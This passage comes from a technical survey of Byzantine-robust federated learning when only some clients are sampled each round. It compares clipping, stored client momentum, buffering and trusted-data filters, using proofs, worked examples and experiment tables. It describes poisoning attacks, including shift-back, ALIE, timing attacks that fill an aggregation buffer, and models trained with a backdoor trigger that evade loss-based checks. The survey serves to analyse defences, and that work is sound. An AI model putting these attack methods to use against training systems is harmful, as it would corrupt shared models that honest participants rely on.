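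These constants are so large that the bound is useless for prediction, as with FedRo. Unlike FedRo's theorem, this one covers runs with any number of small rounds in which most sampled clients are malicious. If all clients have the same data, ζ² is zero and the lasting error vanishes. For losses that are steep wherever they are far from their minimum, the excess loss even shrinks by a constant factor each round.

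The drawback is slow training. The largest step size the theorem permits is roughly proportional to θ. With the values above and one large round in a hundred, it is about 3,000 times smaller than 1/L, a standard choice for gradient descent. These short steps also provide much of the protection, since a sample made up entirely of malicious clients can then change the estimate by less than 0.1% of its length.

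Allouah and colleagues object that dividing by θ makes the lasting error 1/θ times the best achievable. They add that θ has to be small, because clients compute gradients on all their data in large rounds. To keep the total computation comparable to FedRo's, θ should be about one divided by the number of examples on each client. With 500 examples per phone, the bound would be about 500 times larger than it needs to be.

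This criticism of the bound is fair, but the method may do better than the bound. Each large round replaces the estimate, so the estimate carries heterogeneity error only from the latest large round. The errors that small rounds add depend on how far the model moves, not on ζ². This gives no reason to expect the lasting error to grow when large rounds become rarer.

The first author's dissertation, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, supports this view. It introduces a variant, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP+, for which θ cancels out of the lasting error. With the same values as before, the error is about 8ζ² however rare large rounds are. θ cancels because the proof bounds the errors of small and large rounds separately, and the same approach would probably remove the factor for the original method too. The dissertation also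 analyses versions that do not need full gradients.

In the new variant, the server averages the clipped differences in small rounds and uses a robust rule only in large ones. This makes sense when most small samples contain no attackers, because a robust rule only adds error to those samples. At q = 10%, a sample of four has no attackers 66% of the time, compared with 12% for a sample of 20. When a small sample does contain attackers, clipping is the only defence, and the permitted step size shrinks as such rounds become more common.

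The dissertation also corrects the original bound, which omits the sampling error that arises when large rounds include only some of the clients. In the example, the correction adds 1.5 to D regardless of the size of the large rounds, unless they include every client. The actual sampling error is much smaller, about ζ²/n′.

### How large the large rounds must be

The server does not clip in large rounds, so a malicious majority there could set the estimate to any value. The proof therefore needs every large round to stay within the rule's tolerance. In the worst case, a large round includes all M malicious clients. If the rule tolerates a share a, then M = qN can be at most a·n′, which gives

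n′ ≥ qN/a.

At q = 10% and a tolerance of 40%, a large round has to include a quarter of all clients. Allouah and colleagues describe the analysis as relying on full participation in these rounds. A quarter is less than that but still impractical on a network of phones. With ten million phones, 2.5 million would have to compute and send a full gradient in the same round.

Large rounds of this size also have to be rare. Malinovsky and colleagues suggest a θ of at most n/n′, so that large rounds do not dominate the communication cost. With n = 100 clients in a small round, this gives:

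| Clients in all (N) | Clients in a large round (n′) | Average wait for a large round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 2.5 rounds |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 250 rounds |
| 10 million | 2.5 million | 25,000 rounds |

A run of a few thousand rounds on ten million phones would probably end before its first large round. Errors from bad small rounds would then stay in the estimate for the whole run, along with any error in the first estimate.

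The requirement is so strict because the proof has to guarantee that attackers stay within the tolerance. At q = 10%, a random sample of a few dozen clients would almost always keep them within it. Sampling more clients is still useful because the sampling error of a large round stays in the estimate until the next large round, instead of cancelling over many rounds as in federated averaging. With 1,000 clients per large round, the mean squared error would be about a thousandth of ζ², which is probably acceptable.

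Such a proof would have to allow a small chance of failure, as FedRo's does. It would make the method feasible on phones but also weaken the case for using it. A server that can sometimes reach 1,000 phones can usually reach 100 in every round, and a malicious majority among 100 is very unlikely unless q is close to one half. Clipping would matter mainly to operators who have badly underestimated q, or who want very small rounds to reduce communication.

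Malinovsky and colleagues also prove that sampling can match the convergence rate of full participation while using far fewer clients per round. But this result requires small rounds to satisfy n ≥ qN/a too. That condition rules out a malicious majority, so the result doesn't show how well clipping limits the harm from one.

### Sampling four of twenty clients

In their first experiment, Malinovsky and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on the standard a9a dataset. The server sampled four clients per round from 15 honest and five malicious ones. Every client had the whole dataset, so their data did not differ.

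The malicious clients used a new attack called shift-back. As long as they were not in the majority, they behaved honestly. When they were, each of them sent the vector from the current model back to the starting model. The hypergeometric formula gives the chances for each sample:

| Malicious clients among the four | Chance in one round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28.2% |
| 1 | 47.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 3.1% |
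| 4 | 0.1% |

At least half of the sampled clients are malicious in about 25% of rounds, and more than half are in about 3%. Attackers that wait for a strict majority attack about once in 31 rounds and behave honestly otherwise.

Without clipping, this kept the model stuck near its starting point, because the attackers kept undoing the progress of the honest rounds. With clipping, the model converged to the exact solution, and the remaining error fell by a roughly constant factor per round. Shift-back is easy for clipping to stop because the vector back to the start gets longer as training progresses, while the clipping level falls, so the server removes more and more of the vector.

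Clipping also worked for every λ tested, though a poor choice slowed training. For the same total computation, training converged faster with clipping and four sampled clients than with all 20 clients and no clipping.

The aggregation rule had little effect on these results. The server put the four updates into buckets of two and took the coordinate-wise median of the bucket averages. With only two buckets, this median is the average of all four updates, which a single attacker can control. This weakness did not matter here because the attackers attacked only when they outnumbered the honest clients, and no rule that uses only the four updates can defend against a malicious majority.

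Malinovsky and colleagues call this the most favourable setting for the method and acknowledge that other attacks might hurt clipping more than they hurt methods without it. For example, attackers could send vectors just within the clipping level in every round, not only when they have a majority.

### A recipe for other methods

The same paper suggests a simpler way to add clipping to almost any robust method. Let gᵢ be whatever client i would normally send, such as a gradient or its client momentum. The server subtracts its previous estimate g from each gᵢ, clips the result, aggregates and adds:

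g′ = g + A(clip(g₁ − g), …, clip(gₙ − g)).

The clipping level is again λ times the distance the model has just moved. The method uses no large rounds or full gradients, so it would be easy to use with phones. However, it has no convergence proof, and Malinovsky and colleagues leave a proof for client momentum as an open problem.

They tested the recipe on the MNIST handwritten digits with a neural network, using client momentum because the kind of noise reduction in Byz-VR-MARINA-PP works poorly for neural networks. Five of the 20 clients were malicious, the honest clients held different data, and the server again sampled 20% of clients per round. The attackers used ALIE, shift-back, reversed signs or wrong labels, and the server used the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, both with bucketing.

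In these tests, clipping did about as well as no clipping or better, and neither rule withstood the shift-back attack without it. The paper reports the results only as curves, which show that clipping can stop an attack that otherwise ruins training. But classifying digits is an easy task, and a moderate loss of accuracy may hardly show on it.

### Why the recipe can bias training

The recipe clips a different quantity from Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, the method with the proof. In Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, an honest client sends the change in its own gradient, which shrinks as the model's updates get smaller. In the recipe, the server clips the difference between the client's gradient and an estimate for all clients. That difference includes the client's heterogeneity and noise, which do not shrink with the updates. Because the clipping level still shrinks, the server eventually clips honest clients too.

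In the dialect example, nine clients have a gradient of 0 and a dialect writer has 10, so the correct average is 1. Suppose no client is malicious, the server uses a plain average, and its estimate is already 1. The clients' differences from the estimate are −1 for the nine and 9 for the dialect writer. These average zero, so the estimate stays correct without clipping. With a clipping level of 1, the dialect writer's 9 becomes 1, the average becomes −0.8, and the estimate falls to 0.2. If the same clients keep reporting at this clipping level, the estimate falls to 0.12 in the next round and eventually settles at about 0.11, a ninth of the correct value.

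Clipping also limits how fast the estimate can change. The model moves by γ‖g‖, so one round can change the estimate by at most λγ times its length if the aggregation rule is an average or any other rule that does not lengthen its inputs. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.01, the limit is 1% per round, and halving the estimate takes at least 69 rounds. With λ = 100 and γ = 0.1, the limit is ten times its length, and a malicious-majority round could reverse the estimate and make it nine times as long. The operator has to find a setting between these extremes, and the right one may change during training.

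In the 25-client comparison by Otsuka and colleagues, federated averaging collapsed but the recipe with client momentum did not. The recipe was less accurate than their own method, which stores updates from absent clients. When clients held different data, the recipe's results varied widely between runs and it sometimes failed completely.

In a second test, with no attackers, Otsuka and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, a participation probability of 0.5 and a plain average. The recipe had the highest loss and the lowest accuracy of the four methods, whether or not clients had similar data. They attribute this to the bias from clipping, which they say does harm unless the operator chooses λ with particular care.

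Their explanation is plausible, since there were no attackers and no robust rule to cause errors. The experiment does not separate the effect of the bias from that of the limit on how fast the estimate can change, but both come from clipping. Otsuka and colleagues tried only three values of λ (1, 10 and 100), so a finer search might have narrowed the gap, though it would have required more tuning. The other three methods avoid this tuning because they have no λ.

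Otsuka and colleagues did not run Byz-VR-MARINA-PP itself, so these results are little evidence of how well it works. They object that it needs large batches or full gradients, which are inefficient for deep learning, and that its noise reduction performs poorly there. Malinovsky and colleagues agree about the noise reduction. For neural networks, this leaves only the recipe, which has no proof. No one has tested either version with more than 25 clients.

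In *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) prove convergence for a method that combines clipping, momentum and robust aggregation while also protecting privacy. They point out that most analyses of private training neglect the bias that clipping causes. However, their robustness condition applies to vectors from all clients, so the proof does not cover the case where attackers dominate a small sample.

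## Storing updates from absent clients

Clipping limits the harm that malicious clients can do once they are the majority of a sample. The server can instead keep them from becoming a majority of the robust rule's input by adding old updates from clients outside the sample. Otsuka and colleagues do this in DeMoA (delayed momentum aggregation). The server stores one vector for every client in the population and in each round applies the rule to all N vectors, fresh and stored, so the malicious share of the rule's input is always q.

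The press release *New federated learning algorithm enables private, robust, and fast AI development* describes a case in which the server samples three of ten clients and two of the three are malicious. If the other eight clients are honest, this happens in about 7% of rounds. Suppose the three clients send −10, −10 and 1.0, which have a median of −10. The seven clients outside the sample last sent 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. Including these stored updates brings the median to 0.95, close to the honest average of 1.025.

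Storing updates also removes the need for a safety margin in b. Since all M malicious clients are present in every round, the operator can set b to M if M is known. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, the trimmed mean has a proved κ of 2.7. Sampling 11 of the 25 without storing updates also rules out a malicious majority, but the trimmed mean then has to tolerate five malicious updates out of 11, and its proved κ is 180.

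In return, malicious clients influence every round, including those they miss, and the stored honest vectors describe earlier versions of the model.

### From MIFA to DeMoA

Storing updates began as a way to handle unreliable phones. *Fast Federated Learning in the Presence of Arbitrary Device Unavailability* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed MIFA, in which the server keeps each device's latest update and averages all N of them in every round. This gives each phone the same weight however rarely it connects, whereas averaging only the updates that had just arrived would give too much weight to phones that are often online. According to the review *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025), MIFA converged faster than three versions of federated averaging in tests with 100 devices.

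MIFA does not protect against attacks, because it still takes a plain average. If a malicious client sent a huge vector, that vector would stay in the average until the client took part again.

DeMoA replaces the average with a robust rule, and stores each client's momentum instead of its last update, to reduce gradient noise. Let v be a client's stored vector, g its new gradient and α a weight between 0 and 1. In each round, v becomes

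(1 − αp)v + αg if the client takes part, and
(1 − αp)v if it does not.

Ordinary client momentum multiplies the old vector v by 1 − α, but only in rounds when the client takes part. DeMoA shrinks v less, multiplying it by 1 − αp, but does so in every round. The factor contains p because a client adds αg in a fraction p of rounds, which averages αpg per round. Shrinking removes αpv per round, so the additions and removals balance when v equals g.

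Suppose a client's gradient is always 1, α and p are both 0.1, and the client takes part exactly every tenth round. Its vector loses 1% per round and gains 0.1 each time the client takes part, so it moves between about 0.96 and 1.05. With random participation, the gaps between turns vary, and the vector has a standard deviation of about 0.21 around the correct value of 1.

An earlier version of the method, D-Byz-SGDM, left absent clients' vectors unchanged, as MIFA does. Otsuka and colleagues justify the new factor by comparing variances. They write that random participation gives a shrinking vector a variance of α²p(1 − p)‖g‖² per round, and that leaving absent clients' vectors unchanged adds α²p(1 − p)‖v‖².

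The comparison omits the inner product of v and g. Without shrinking, the vector changes by α(g − v) if the client takes part and stays the same otherwise, so the variance is α²p(1 − p)‖g − v‖². The published formula is correct only if v and g are perpendicular. When the stored vector is already close to the gradient, as intended, not shrinking it gives the lower variance. In the example, a vector that started at 1 would stay at exactly 1 without shrinking.

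Shrinking could still help when gradients change a lot between a client's turns, since it gives old vectors less influence. But the effect is small, because over an average gap of 1/p rounds a vector is multiplied by about e^(−α). For α = 0.1, it shrinks by about 10%, whatever p is.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The convergence theorem limits the average squared gradient over the run to about

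60cqζ²

plus terms that fade at least as fast as 1/√(pT). The constant c depends on the robust rule, and cq plays the same part as κ. Gradient noise appears only in the fading terms, thanks to momentum, whereas FedRo's lasting error includes σ²/K. The theorem holds however many rounds have a malicious majority among the sampled clients.

For D-Byz-SGDM, Otsuka and colleagues proved a bound of 60cqζ²/p on the lasting error, which is ten times the new bound at p = 0.1. The improvement may come from a tighter proof rather than a better method. They also argued that no algorithm could avoid dividing by p, but the new theorem contradicts this. Their counterexample satisfies the heterogeneity limit only when p is above about 0.78, where dividing by p makes little difference.

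The new theorem has strict conditions. Every client must take part in the first round, so that each stored vector starts as a real gradient. Gu and colleagues make the same assumption for MIFA. In addition, the malicious share must satisfy

q < 1 / (60c(B² + α(1 − p))),

where B is zero if heterogeneity stays below ζ² everywhere and positive if it may grow with the gradient. In Otsuka and colleagues' example, c is 10 and the limit is 1/(600(1 − p)), which corresponds to α = 1 and B = 0. That allows q up to 0.33% at p = 0.5 and 0.19% at p = 0.1. At p = 0.1, a population would need at least 541 clients before the theorem allowed even one to be malicious.

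The limit is this low partly because of the shrinking. Random participation makes honest clients' vectors differ in proportion to the gradient's length, even if all clients have the same data. With too many attackers, the rule's error could then be as large as the gradient. A smaller α reduces these differences. At p = 0.1, α = 0.1 raises the limit to 1.9%, but a limit of 20% would need α below 0.01.

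The step size must also stay below about a tenth of p/L, where L again measures how fast gradients can change. This limit keeps the model moving slowly enough for the stored vectors to remain roughly correct until their clients return.

### Experiments with 25 clients

Otsuka and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at p = 0.5 and p = 0.1, under five attacks and with four robust aggregation rules. In these experiments, 20% of clients were malicious, about a hundred times the share the theorem allows in the example at p = 0.1, so the experiments test whether the method works under conditions its proof doesn't cover.

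DeMoA was the most accurate method in most settings, but it did poorly with some of the four rules. Otsuka and colleagues show those results only as curves. Keeping attackers in the minority is evidently not enough for some rules. The rule must also handle honest vectors that differ in age as well as in data.

DeMoA was designed for rounds in which most sampled clients are malicious, but the tests at p = 0.5 contain few of them. On MNIST, D-Byz-SGDM trained for 300 rounds in each of three runs with different random draws, and about two such rounds would be expected across the three runs. A single run of the same length at p = 0.1 would contain more than 50, which makes it a much harder test.

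Storing vectors can help even without attackers. In a test with 20 honest clients and p = 0.5, D-Byz-SGDM did better than federated averaging with client momentum, whether or not clients had similar data. Otsuka and colleagues suggest that the stored vectors reduce the drift caused by differences between clients' data. For example, if two of the 20 clients write in a dialect, the server counts both in every round, even when they are absent. This benefit depends on the server averaging the vectors, as it did in this test, because a median would still discard the two clients' vectors.

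In all these tests, clients returned every two to ten rounds on average, so their stored vectors were rarely more than a few dozen rounds old.

### Stored vectors on a network of phones

Otsuka and colleagues present DeMoA as a method for hospitals, phones and banks. They note that it needs no extra communication and no more memory than training in which every client takes part, but nobody trains that way with ten million phones. A model with one million parameters takes up four megabytes at four bytes each, so storing a vector for each of ten million phones takes 40 terabytes. Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge that memory is a concern at scale.

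The table shows how storage and waiting times grow. The first row is the test population at p = 0.1. In the other rows, the server samples 1,000 clients per round.

| Clients in all (N) | Storage | Rounds until half have taken part | Average rounds until all have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 MB | 7 | 37 |
| 10,000 | 40 GB | 7 | 93 |
| 100,000 | 400 GB | 69 | 1,200 |
| 1 million | 4 TB | 693 | 14,400 |
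| 10 million | 40 TB | 6,931 | 167,000 |

A large company can store 40 terabytes, but the server must also process all of it in every round. To compute the coordinate-wise median, it must find the middle value of ten million numbers for each of a million parameters. To run Krum, it would have to compute about 50 trillion distances between vectors.

A larger obstacle is that most of the stored vectors would still be zero. DeMoA's vectors start at zero, and the server cannot get all ten million phones to report in the first round. After 3,000 rounds, only 26% of the phones have taken part, so the other 74% still have zero vectors. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum's choice are then all zero, so the model would not change at any point in the run.

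Even if every phone did report in the first round, most of the stored vectors would soon be out of date. If the model has a single parameter x whose gradient is also x, and training starts at x = 10, all stored vectors start at 10. Over the next 3,000 rounds, about 74% of the phones never return, and with α = 0.1 their vectors shrink by only 3% in total. The median therefore stays between 9.7 and 10, whatever the value of x. With a step size of 0.01, x passes its best value, 0, after about 100 rounds and ends at about −285.

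The theorem rules this out by limiting the step size. With p = 0.0001 and L = 1, the largest permitted step size is about 0.00001, which would move the model only from 10 to 9.7 in 3,000 rounds. A step size in between could bring the model close to 0 by the end of the run, but only by luck, because the median doesn't reflect the model's current position.

Even if the server left out phones it has never heard from, adding older vectors would make the input less accurate and hardly any safer, because a malicious majority is practically impossible at q = 20% with 1,000 phones in each sample. DeMoA suits smaller populations, where clients return often and the server can contact only a few at a time. For 100 hospitals, the server would need 400 megabytes of storage with the same model.

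Like other defences that keep a record of each client, DeMoA conflicts with secure aggregation and depends on reliable client identities. An attacker that can return under new names could leave a stored vector under each one, increasing its share of the aggregation rule's input.

Gu and colleagues suggest saving memory in MIFA by having each device store its own last update and send the server only the difference between that update and the new one. The server then needs to keep only the average, and it could learn the sum of the differences through secure aggregation. *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* warns that some devices lack the storage for this. The method also does not work for DeMoA, because a median or Krum needs the individual vectors, not just their average.

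### Waiting for more clients

A server that can reach only a few phones at a time could instead collect updates over several rounds before it changes the model. Suppose it reaches ten phones per round and q is 20%. If it sends out the same model for six rounds, it collects 60 updates, more than the 57 that FedRo requires for 500 model changes. All 60 are computed from the same model, so they are equivalent to one random sample of 60, and FedRo's guarantee applies. No phone has to return, and the server deletes the updates after using them.

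The server now needs 3,000 rounds to change the model 500 times. Training need not be six times slower, though, because each change uses six times as many updates and is more accurate. The sampling error in FedRo's bound depends on the total number of updates, which is the same as if the server had changed the model in each of the 3,000 rounds.

The server should count each client only once. On a large network, honest phones almost never take part twice within six rounds, but an attacker could try to report repeatedly.

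Maric and Abbas recommend this kind of waiting for networks with intermittent connections. If too few clients report, the server should skip or postpone the change to the model and accumulate updates until the sample is large enough. For Krum, they suggest a minimum of twice the expected number of malicious clients plus three. That is too low, because a sample can contain more malicious clients than expected. At q = 20%, a sample of five meets the minimum, since one malicious client is expected. But 26% of such samples contain two or more, and Krum's original condition allows only one.

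### Updates that arrive at different times

In asynchronous training, the server can update the model while some clients are still training. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) describes FedBuff, a widely used asynchronous method. Each client starts from the current model when it gets its task and sends its update when it finishes. The server collects updates in a buffer and changes the model once the buffer holds a set number. Whenever a client finishes, the server can give a new task to another, so slow phones don't delay fast ones.

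FedBuff averages the updates, so it is not a defence. But a robust rule could replace the average, and the buffer size could be set to the sample size that FedRo requires.

Some asynchronous methods change the model after every update, so a robust rule has no other updates to compare it with. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) points out that the server then can't reliably judge an update unless it has its own training data. The paper proposes keeping several buffers on the server, assigning clients to them through a mapping table, and applying a robust rule across the buffers. Because a client's updates always go to the same buffer, an attacker can't fill several buffers by sending updates more often.

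However, one attacker can spoil a whole buffer's contents, as with bucketing. With a fixed assignment, protection is guaranteed only if there are fewer than half as many malicious clients as buffers. A server with 100 buffers would be guaranteed to withstand up to 49 malicious clients, but a network of ten million phones with q = 1% has 100,000. The server would have to rely on chance to keep most of them out of any one change to the model.

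Asynchronous training also makes honest updates differ more. In the example with one parameter and a step size of 0.1, the model moves from 10 to 9, 8.1 and 7.29. Four honest clients with identical data and no noise, each starting from a different one of these versions, send gradients of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. Their average is 8.6, about 18% above the correct gradient for the current model. If all four had started from the current model, they would all have sent 7.29, and the robustness guarantee would have required the rule to return exactly that value. Because they started from different versions, their updates have a standard deviation of about 1, and attackers can hide a bias within that spread.

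Evidence from 2025 suggests that attackers can exploit this. In *PoiSAFL*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues studied semi-asynchronous training, in which the server combines the faster clients' models without waiting for the rest. They argue that the inconsistency between honest clients' models makes malicious models harder to notice. Their attack keeps the malicious models' performance and distance from other models within the normal range, and it defeated three typical kinds of robust defence.

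Attackers can also choose when to send their updates. Suppose 1,000 phones are working on tasks at any time, 100 of them malicious, and the server changes the model after every 57 updates. If the attackers hold back their finished updates and send 57 at once, they can fill the whole buffer even though q is only 10%. A server that keeps the model fixed and picks its 57 clients in advance is much less exposed, because attackers who wait cannot take the places of honest clients in the sample.

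## Judging updates by trusted data, and voting among separate models

A server that has some training examples of its own can judge an update without comparing it with other clients' updates. For instance, it can apply the update to the model and check whether the model does better on those examples. This can work even when most of the sampled clients are malicious, because their number doesn't affect the check. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) call these examples a root dataset and argue that about 100 are often enough. They note that Google has employees type with Gboard to create one.

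### Agreement with the server's own update

In FLTrust, the server trains on its root dataset in every round as if it were a client, which gives it an update u₀ of its own. It then does three things:

1. It gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between the client's update and u₀, or zero if the similarity is negative.
2. It scales every update to the length of u₀.
3. It averages the scaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

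Suppose u₀ is (1, 0), an honest client sends (0.8, 0.6) and two attackers send (−10, 0). The coordinate-wise median is (−10, 0), but FLTrust gives both attackers a score of zero and returns (0.8, 0.6). If the attackers send (1, 10) instead, each gets a score of 0.1, the honest client gets 0.8, and FLTrust returns (0.66, 0.68).

In most of the tests by Cao and colleagues, all 100 clients took part in every round and 20 were malicious. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's error rate was at most 20% under every attack tested, compared with 16% for plain averaging without attackers. The trimmed mean's error rate reached 72% and the median's reached 82%. On handwritten digits spread evenly across clients, FLTrust's error rate stayed at 4% even when 60% of clients were malicious. FLTrust still benefited from the clients' data. With digits spread unevenly and no attackers, its error rate was 5%, compared with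 21% for a model trained only on the 100 root examples.

The server divides the trust scores by their sum, so only their relative sizes matter. If all three clients in the example were attackers sending (1, 10), FLTrust would return (0.1, 1.0), a full-length step almost at right angles to the server's own. Noisy honest updates may have a similarity of only 0.1 to u₀, so an attacker who guesses the server's direction well enough to reach 0.7 gets as much weight as seven such clients.

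The bound in Cao and colleagues' theorem does not support their claim that FLTrust keeps the model close to the best one for any number of malicious clients. A gradient step of size α reduces the distance to the best model by at most a fraction αL, but the bound adds 2αL to account for the attackers, so the bound never shrinks. The evidence for FLTrust is therefore experimental.

### Improvement in the loss

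Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, had already used trusted data in a different way. Their server scores an update u by

f(x) − f(x + u) − ρ‖u‖²,

where f is the loss on a few trusted examples and ρ is a small constant. The score is high if the update lowers the loss and is not too long. The server picks new examples in each round after the updates have arrived, so attackers can't tailor their updates to them. It then averages the n − b updates with the highest scores.

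Here b can be more than half of n, as long as it is at least m and leaves at least one update. But a higher b increases the lasting error in Zeno's convergence bound, which is proportional to (b − m + 1)(n − m)/(n − b)². With 20 clients, 12 of them malicious, this factor is 0.125 for b = 12 and 64 for b = 19.

*Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mistake in Zeno's proof. The server selects updates that do well on certain examples, so their improvement on those examples overstates the real improvement. Zeno's experiments scored updates on only four examples at a time, so luck could affect the scores a lot.

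A sounder argument, in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), assumes that the trusted loss and the true loss differ by at most δ for every model. If the server adopts the client model with the lowest trusted loss, that loss is no higher than the average trusted loss of the honest clients' models. Switching from trusted to true loss changes each of these two values by at most δ, so the adopted model's true loss is at most 2δ above the honest clients' average true loss, even if an attacker sent it.

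The argument requires only one honest client per round, and random sampling almost always includes one. At q = 60%, at least half of a sample of 20 clients is malicious in 87% of rounds, but all 20 clients are malicious in only 0.004% of rounds.

The size of δ is a harder problem. In the paper, δ shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trusted examples, but the error of an average over random examples normally shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. If the trusted examples come from a different source than the clients' data, collecting more of them doesn't bring δ to zero.

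Adopting a single client's model also wastes the other honest updates. The same paper therefore splits the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group and averages the models in the low-loss group. This excludes some clients even when all are honest.

### FedGreed

Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, let the trusted loss decide how many models to average. A round goes as follows:

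1. The server sends the model to the clients, and each returns a locally trained model.
2. The server computes each returned model's loss on the trusted data and ranks the models from lowest to highest.
3. It starts with the best model and averages in the next one on the list.
4. If the average has a lower trusted loss than before, the server keeps it and tries the next model. Otherwise it discards the last addition and stops.
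5. The result is the new shared model.

Suppose the models have one parameter and the trusted loss is the squared distance from 1.0. Three honest clients return 0.9, 1.2 and 0.7, and four attackers return −10. The server starts with 0.9 and adds 1.2 to get an average of 1.05. Adding 0.7 would move the average to 0.93, which is slightly worse, so the server stops at 1.05. It has excluded all four attackers, even though they are the majority, but also one honest client.

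FedGreed does not need an estimate of the number of attackers. It assumes at least one honest client per round, and according to the paper, the server can act as that client by training on trusted data.

The experiments ran for 50 rounds with ten clients, all taking part in every round, and the attacks began in round 10. The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, from round 10 onward.

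| Clients' data | Attack | 3 malicious | 5 malicious | 8 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly different | none | 64.7 | 65.3 | 64.0 |
| Mildly different | wrong labels | 63.2 | 61.6 | 52.5 |
| Mildly different | random noise | 63.4 | 61.6 | 32.8 |
| Very different | none | 51.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Very different | wrong labels | 43.5 | 37.6 | 17.4 |
| Very different | random noise | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.2 |

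When clients' data differed mildly and eight attackers used wrong labels, FedGreed reached 52.5% accuracy, far above the median's 8.6%. When the data differed greatly, just three attackers sending noise reduced FedGreed's accuracy to the level of guessing, while MultiKrum reached 23.8%.

The paper attributes this to honest clients with very skewed data, whose updates may barely reduce the trusted loss. For example, a client whose photographs are nearly all of cats returns a model that does badly on everything else, and the server can no longer tell it from a noisy one. FedGreed makes the problem worse because it adopts the best returned model without checking whether it is better than the server's current one.

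### Weighting by improvement

Bant avoids that mistake by leaving out any update that would raise the trusted loss. The server weights the others by how much they lower that loss, blended with each client's weight from the previous round. This steadies training when an honest client has an unlucky round, but it depends on client histories, which few phones have. A variant, AutoBant, needs no history. Each round, it searches for the weights that give the combined model the lowest trusted loss.

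Molodtsov and colleagues prove that both methods converge when at least one client is honest in each round. The error that remains depends on how much clients' data differ and on the size of the trusted dataset. They also describe an extension to sampled clients, and the analysis of that extension depends on the smallest number of honest participants in any round.

In an experiment from the preprint *Bant* (2025), five hospitals trained a model to detect atrial fibrillation from electrocardiograms, and the server had 100 recordings from a public dataset. Without attackers, Bant, FLTrust and Zeno all had an F1 score of about 0.8 (1 is perfect). When three of the five hospitals sent random gradients, Bant scored 0.81, FLTrust 0.17 and Zeno 0.09. When two hospitals used the ALIE attack, Bant scored 0.77, FLTrust 0.12 and Zeno 0.09. Without an attack, a round with Bant took about 12% longer than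 one with plain averaging.

Molodtsov and colleagues attribute FLTrust's failures to its reliance on an honest majority, but that can't fully explain them. Three of the five hospitals were honest in the ALIE test, and FLTrust scored 0.75 when three of the five used wrong labels. The attackers may have received higher trust scores than the honest hospitals, whose recordings came from a different source than the server's.

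### A test with sampled clients

In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) tested a loss-based filter with client sampling. The server scores updates much as Zeno does, drops the worse half, takes the geometric median of the rest and clips the result to a fixed length. It then trains the model further on its own 900 examples.

They sampled 20 clients per round, from 450 for handwritten characters and from 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They deliberately gave the server data that did not match the clients'. For the characters, it had letters and digits in a computer font. For CIFAR-10, it had photographs from another collection, with no frogs, which are one of the CIFAR-10 classes. Training on the server's data alone gave an accuracy of about 22% on both tasks. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, when clients' data differed strongly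 from one another.

| Task | Malicious share | Geometric median and clipping | With filter | With server training | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0% | 85.0 | 84.1 | 84.9 | 83.5 |
| Characters | 30% | 81.5 | 67.1 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| Characters | 60% | 4.8 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 71.4 | 67.4 | 71.1 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 61.4 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 64.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 11.8 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 44.6 |

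Neither addition works alone at 60%, but training succeeds with both. This is a demanding test of sampling, because even a perfect filter that dropped half of each sample would leave attackers with at least half of the remaining updates in about 12% of rounds. The attacks were less demanding. Half of the malicious clients reversed the sign of their updates, the other half used wrong labels, and none adapted to the filter. The method has no convergence proof.

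### What the trusted data leave out

Suppose the second coordinate of the model matters only for a dialect, and the root dataset contains no dialect text. The server's update is (1, 0), nine ordinary clients also send (1, 0), and one client who writes in the dialect sends (1, 10). The correct average in the second coordinate is 1, but FLTrust returns about 0.01. The dialect writer's update is the same vector the attackers sent in the earlier example, and FLTrust suppresses both.

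A rule based only on loss can err in the opposite direction. If the trusted loss doesn't depend on the second coordinate, the dialect writer's update passes, but so does any other change to that coordinate. An attacker can train on ordinary examples along with examples containing a backdoor trigger, and send a model that does as well as an honest one on the trusted data. The 2δ bound still holds, but it limits only the average loss, not the model's behaviour on rare inputs. Without relevant examples in the trusted data, the server must choose between losing unusual honest data and letting backdoors through.

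Of the methods above, only FLTrust's experiments included a backdoor attack, which succeeded at most 3% of the time. But the attackers multiplied their updates by the number of clients, and FLTrust's scaling undoes that multiplication.

Mai and colleagues also tried a filter that accepts only updates pointing in roughly the same direction as the server's. In one setting without attackers, accuracy fell from 85% to 61%. Training on the server's data had moved the model to a point where the filter rejected the sampled clients' updates, and learning stopped.

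Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust works as long as the root data don't differ too much from the clients'. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also takes its reference direction from a root dataset and has the same requirement. FedGreed's experiments assumed more favorable conditions, with half of the standard test set (5,000 images) as trusted data. Molodtsov and colleagues object that a representative sample of every device's data is unrealistic and undermines the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. All these methods also conflict with secure aggregation.

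Only one of them has results for clients sampled from a larger population:

| Method | Trusted examples | Clients in the main tests | Clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
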